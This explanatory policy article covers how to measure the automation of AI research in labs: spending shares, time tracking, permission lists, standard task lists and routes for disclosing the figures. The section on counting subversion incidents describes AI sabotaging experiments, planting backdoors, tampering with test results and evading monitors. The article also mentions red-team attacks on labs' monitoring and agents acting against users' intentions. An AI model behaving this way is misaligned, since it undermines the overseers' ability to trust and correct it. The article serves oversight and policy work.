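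The Institute for Progress also sees a danger in leaving officials uninformed. If rapid automation caused a visible disaster, voters would demand action, and a government that knew little about the labs might respond crudely, for example by banning new data centres. Such a ban would also stop people from using AI for work unrelated to building the next model.

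## Proposed measures of research automation

A law requiring labs to report on research automation would first have to say what to measure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Most of the team work or have worked at GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI.

The proposed measures would track human oversight of AI research as well as its speed. The "oversight gap" is the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow this gap, because agents leave detailed logs and a lab can monitor them continuously, which employees would never accept. It could also widen the gap, because agents produce more code and experiments than people can check, and researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors.

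Eight of the measures describe what happens inside a lab:

| Measure | What it can detect | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share of research spending | Money moving from people to machines | The lab's accountants | Bigger training runs and dearer chips also raise it |
| Division of compute | Growing use of AI agents inside the lab | Managers of the lab's chips | Labs may sort the same work differently |
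| Researchers' time | People moving from writing code to checking it | The lab, through tracking software | It misses thinking away from the screen |
| AI's part in major decisions | Models influencing training runs or releases | The staff who approve them | Staff may play down AI's part |
| Permission lists | Actions that AI can take without approval | The lab's managers | Approval may be a formality |
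| Defects in AI-made work | Errors that got past reviewers | The lab's engineers | Careless labs find fewer defects |
| Subversion incidents | AI sabotaging research or hiding misbehaviour | The lab's monitoring staff | AI may evade detection |
| Number of researchers | People leaving as AI takes over | The lab, and partly public profiles | Staff numbers may grow until automation is nearly complete |

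The other six measures are tests of AI models, estimates of how efficiently labs use compute, and staff surveys. Labs could learn more from these by comparing the results for safety research with those for research that makes models more capable. If a survey found that AI had doubled the output of the team training the next model but added only 20% to that of the team testing its safety, safeguards could fall behind even though both teams were working faster. Chan and colleagues think safety research may well be harder to speed up, because progress is harder to measure when models can hide their misbehaviour.

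### When spending moves from salaries to compute

The capital share is the percentage of a lab's research and development (R&D) spending that goes on compute:

100 × compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending.

If AI agents take over work from people, compute should make up a larger share of a lab's R&D spending, because the lab would spend relatively less on salaries and more on the chips that run the agents. Chan and colleagues consider this share one of the easiest measures to collect, because companies already track these costs for their budgets and taxes. OpenAI's share was about 42% in 2025, based on Epoch's figures of about $8 billion for compute out of $19 billion in R&D expenses.

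The share can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation. The table uses invented numbers, in millions of dollars, to show three possible second years for a hypothetical lab that spends $1 billion on R&D in its first year.

| | First year | Agents replace staff | Bigger training run | Dearer chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 400 | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| Compute for training runs | 250 | 250 | 500 | 375 |
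| Compute for experiments | 200 | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Compute for the lab's own agents | 50 | 150 | 50 | 75 |
| Data and other costs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| **Capital share** | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **Agents' part of the compute** | 10% | 25% | 7% | 10% |

The capital share rises from 50% to 60% in all three versions, but AI replaces people in only one. In another, the lab pays for a bigger training run, and its researchers may work exactly as before. In the third, chip prices rise by half, and the lab spends more without getting more compute.

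An outsider could use the bottom row to tell the cases apart, since the agents' share of compute rises only where agents replace staff. But a lab is less likely to publish that figure than the capital share. Chan and colleagues rate the capital share as moderately sensitive and a breakdown of compute as highly sensitive, because the breakdown shows rivals how productively the lab uses its chips.

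Automation can also increase without changing the capital share. Suppose the lab triples its spending on agents to $150 million and also pays its researchers $100 million more, because people who can direct agents well have become more valuable. Compute is then still 50% of spending, at $600 million out of $1.2 billion.

A lab could make its research look less automated by counting spending on the chips that run its AI research agents as a cost of serving customers. An accounting rule shared by all labs would make this harder, and standard tax definitions of R&D might provide one.

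### Time, decisions and permissions

Chan and colleagues propose software that sorts the activity on researchers' screens into categories, such as writing code, designing experiments, directing AI assistants and reviewing their output. A steady shift from writing code to directing and reviewing would be strong evidence of automation. Time records would also show how much of their time Anthropic's researchers now spend coding, which Thomas Kwa could not determine. Under his assumptions, the eightfold rise in the company's code is consistent with either 3.5% or 95%.

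The software would miss an idea someone has on a walk, and employees may object to it or behave differently while it runs. Review time is also hard to interpret without knowing how much work is being reviewed. If researchers double the hours they spend checking AI-written code while the amount of code rises eightfold, the review time per line falls to a quarter of what it was.

Another survey would cover how AI contributed to major decisions, such as launching a training run, dividing compute between teams or releasing a model. A lab could add the questions to its approval process. Managers would record whether a model supplied the options, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. Managers may understate AI's part to protect their reputations. The survey also wouldn't measure the quality of the decisions, so more AI involvement would not necessarily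 mean faster progress.

Permission lists record which actions AI systems may take without a person's approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. They are easy to compile because a lab that uses agents has to set permissions anyway. But requiring a person to approve each action offers little protection if that person approves 200 a day.

### Counting attempts at sabotage

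A lab could also count how often AI subverts its research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) or tampering with test results. Chan and colleagues want labs to record the context of each case, how staff detected it and how severe it was. Labs would also judge whether the model seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions.

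The number of incidents a lab records depends heavily on how well it monitors for them. A lab can estimate how many it misses by telling a model to attempt sabotage in a copy of the lab's research environment, then measuring how often its monitoring catches the attempt. Suppose a lab records 12 real incidents in a year when it catches 30% of these planted attempts, and 24 the next year, when it catches 80%. The true number would have fallen from about 40 to 30, even though the recorded number doubled. This correction works only if real attempts are as easy to catch as planted ones, and a model that hides its actions on its own initiative may be harder to catch.

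Without such a correction, the count makes labs with weak monitoring look safe. Counting defects in AI-made work has the same problem, because an error that every reviewer misses is never counted.

METR has helped two labs look for gaps in their monitoring. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

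METR also collects incidents from several companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR's May 2026 risk report documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, its incidents came from public reports, private reports by companies and cheating in METR's own tests. Such a collection can show that a behaviour exists in several labs' models, but measuring how often it occurs would also require the number of sessions in which agents behaved well.

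### A standard list of research tasks

Labs' figures are hard to compare partly because each lab divides research into tasks differently. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a standard list of tasks, modelled on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks that economists use to study automation. O\*NET itself is too vague for AI research. The first task it lists for the closest job, computer and information research scientist, is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does.

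Epoch's list has more than 60 tasks in six categories that match parts of the research cycle. The category for running things, for example, covers watching training runs for problems, keeping large groups of chips working, and keeping finished models available to users. Epoch splits a task if AI seems likely to automate its parts at very different times. It also rated each task on the automation scale that Anthropic later used for its R&D Automation Index.

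With a shared list, a survey could ask researchers at every lab how much AI speeds up the same task, and software could sort records of AI use into the same categories. Suppose two hypothetical labs report how often their agents complete the tasks that researchers give them:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Success at monitoring training runs | 80% | 90% |
| Success at designing experiments | 20% | 30% |
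| Monitoring as a share of delegated tasks | 75% | 25% |
| **Overall success** | 65% | 45% |

Lab B's agents are better at both tasks, but Lab A seems well ahead because it delegates more of the easy one. With an equal mix of the two tasks, the overall rates would be 50% for Lab A and 60% for Lab B. Outsiders can make that adjustment only if both labs report results by task and use the same definitions.

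A shared list would not make the ratings objective. One lab may say AI "leads" a task when another would say it assists, and Epoch AI admits that its own ratings are quite subjective. Having the same outsiders rate a sample of work from every lab would help. The list will also go out of date. AI systems may not need some of the tasks, such as writing memos summarising results for colleagues, and they may eventually do research in ways that don't resemble human work.

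Once AI does nearly all the work, even an accurate percentage of automated work would be a poor guide to how fast research is going. By Amdahl's law, if AI does 90% of the work in no time, research can go at most 10 times as fast. At 95%, the limit doubles to 20 times. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that automating the last task that needs people could speed up research dramatically while barely changing the measures. They also point out that many of the measures record automation only after it has happened, which may leave little time to respond.

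### Measures that don't need a lab's permission

Outsiders can estimate some of these measures from public sources. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the number of researchers, estimated partly from sites such as LinkedIn, and the division of compute, estimated roughly from company spending. Anyone can also run research benchmarks on released models. Company accounts sometimes allow a rough estimate of the capital share, as they do for OpenAI. Anthropic will have to publish accounts regularly if it lists its shares.

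The public estimates show much more about what a lab has than about how it works. If LinkedIn profiles show that a lab has lost 5% of its researchers, AI may have replaced them, or a rival may have hired them. Headcount may not fall at all, since AI's help can make researchers more valuable until AI can do the work without them. Spending figures rarely show how much compute goes to a lab's own agents, the number that distinguished the three versions of the hypothetical lab.

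Outsiders could also write the time-tracking software and survey questions, which would stop each lab from choosing flattering definitions, but the labs would still have to agree to use them. There is no good public substitute for a lab's own data on time use, permissions, defect rates and most subversion incidents.

### What the Institute for Progress and METR propose

The Institute for Progress wants labs to voluntarily publish figures including how often people review or correct AI's work on each type of task, and how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people. It also wants them to publish how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. That figure alone would remove much of the uncertainty that delayed releases cause.

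The legal duties it supports concern risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents that describe how companies want their models to behave. Three bills in Congress cover most of this:

- The FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would make developers explain how they review risks before using a model internally. They would also send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of those risks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
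- The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, would require reports on an internal model that "when unprompted" has shown it can materially accelerate or automate AI research.
- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report security vulnerabilities, violations of the law or dangers to the public.

The AI Incident Reporting Act deals most directly with acceleration, but the words "when unprompted" could greatly narrow its scope. Agents at the labs mostly work on tasks that people give them, so a lab could argue that even a model that doubled the pace of research had not done so unprompted.

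The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes raising the budget of CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, to at least $84 million a year and its staff to 184. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, suggested $50 million to $100 million. The Institute for Progress considers the centre's autonomy more important than its size, and wants it to have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet. Under its proposal, the centre would also write guidelines in advance, setting risk thresholds for automated research and planning how to move researchers and compute to safer work if a lab crossed one.

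METR focuses on loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop AI systems. It has published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about this danger. METR's president made a related case to a Senate subcommittee in September, calling it critical that policymakers have reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

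METR wants companies to log agent incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the investigations. The Decoder reports that METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. With that access, they could determine whether a particular kind of training had caused the behaviour, which a count of incidents would not show.

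METR has also proposed that developers share more about training and about the abilities of unreleased models, according to PulseAugur's AI-written summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. Developers could give the more sensitive material to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries instead of publishing it. METR acknowledges that disclosure could leak competitive information and discourage developers from looking for risks.

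### Who should see the figures

Labs object that the details of a speed-up would help their rivals. How serious this is depends on who receives the details:

| Route | What rivals learn | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Everything in the report | Everything in the report | Labs may leave out awkward or valuable facts |
| Confidential report to a regulator | Nothing, unless it leaks | Usually very little | Officials may lack the expertise to check it |
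| Average across labs | A little, by subtraction | The industry's overall pace | It can hide one lab that is far ahead |
| Check by an auditor | Nothing, unless it leaks | A verdict, and the evidence the lab allows out | Readers have to trust the auditor |

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring loss-of-control risk and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could verify. Researchers can't develop those methods if only a few auditors see the evidence, which gives publication a scientific advantage over the other routes. The same argument applies to measuring acceleration, where the choice of baseline alone can change the result.

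The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* goes further and considers full transparency. The essay, whose author had run a long process to inform the public about risks at AI companies, objects that evaluators such as METR must now justify in advance every piece of information they want to share. Full transparency would remove that burden, but companies are very unlikely to accept it because it would also expose most of their trade secrets.

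Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive measures, including subversion incidents, AI's role in major decisions, and the division of compute. State laws already provide for confidential reporting of catastrophic risk summaries. Governments could then publish industry-wide averages.

An average helps keep each lab's figure private but can hide the highest one, which matters most. If four labs report an acceleration of 1.1 and a fifth reports 3.1, the average is 1.5, the same as if all five had reported 1.5. A regulator could also publish the highest figure without naming the lab. Rivals might guess which lab it was, but they would not know how it had sped up. Averages give labs little privacy when few of them report. If only two do, each can use the average to work out the other's figure.

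An auditor can examine details that a lab would not publish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the result publicly. Apollo designed this approach for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers, but it could also be used to test claims about research acceleration. A lab might claim that AI had not yet doubled its research speed and state in advance which baseline and data would prove it wrong. The auditor could then publish a clear verdict without describing the lab's methods. METR's inspection of Anthropic showed that a verdict is much less useful when the company can redact the evidence behind it.

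Auditors also need to be independent, and there are few to choose from. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to work as an embedded evaluator, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. METR accepts no money from those labs, but Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

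Money alone won't produce more auditors quickly. METR raised about $71 million in six months, but Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers.

Auditors can also leak secrets, and attackers may find them easier to break into than the labs they audit. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which limit who inside the organisation knows what. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

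As with Anthropic's redactions, labs have a stronger case for keeping breakdowns secret than for keeping totals secret. A lab could publish its overall pace of research without giving up much of its lead, and confidentially report the share of compute its agents use.
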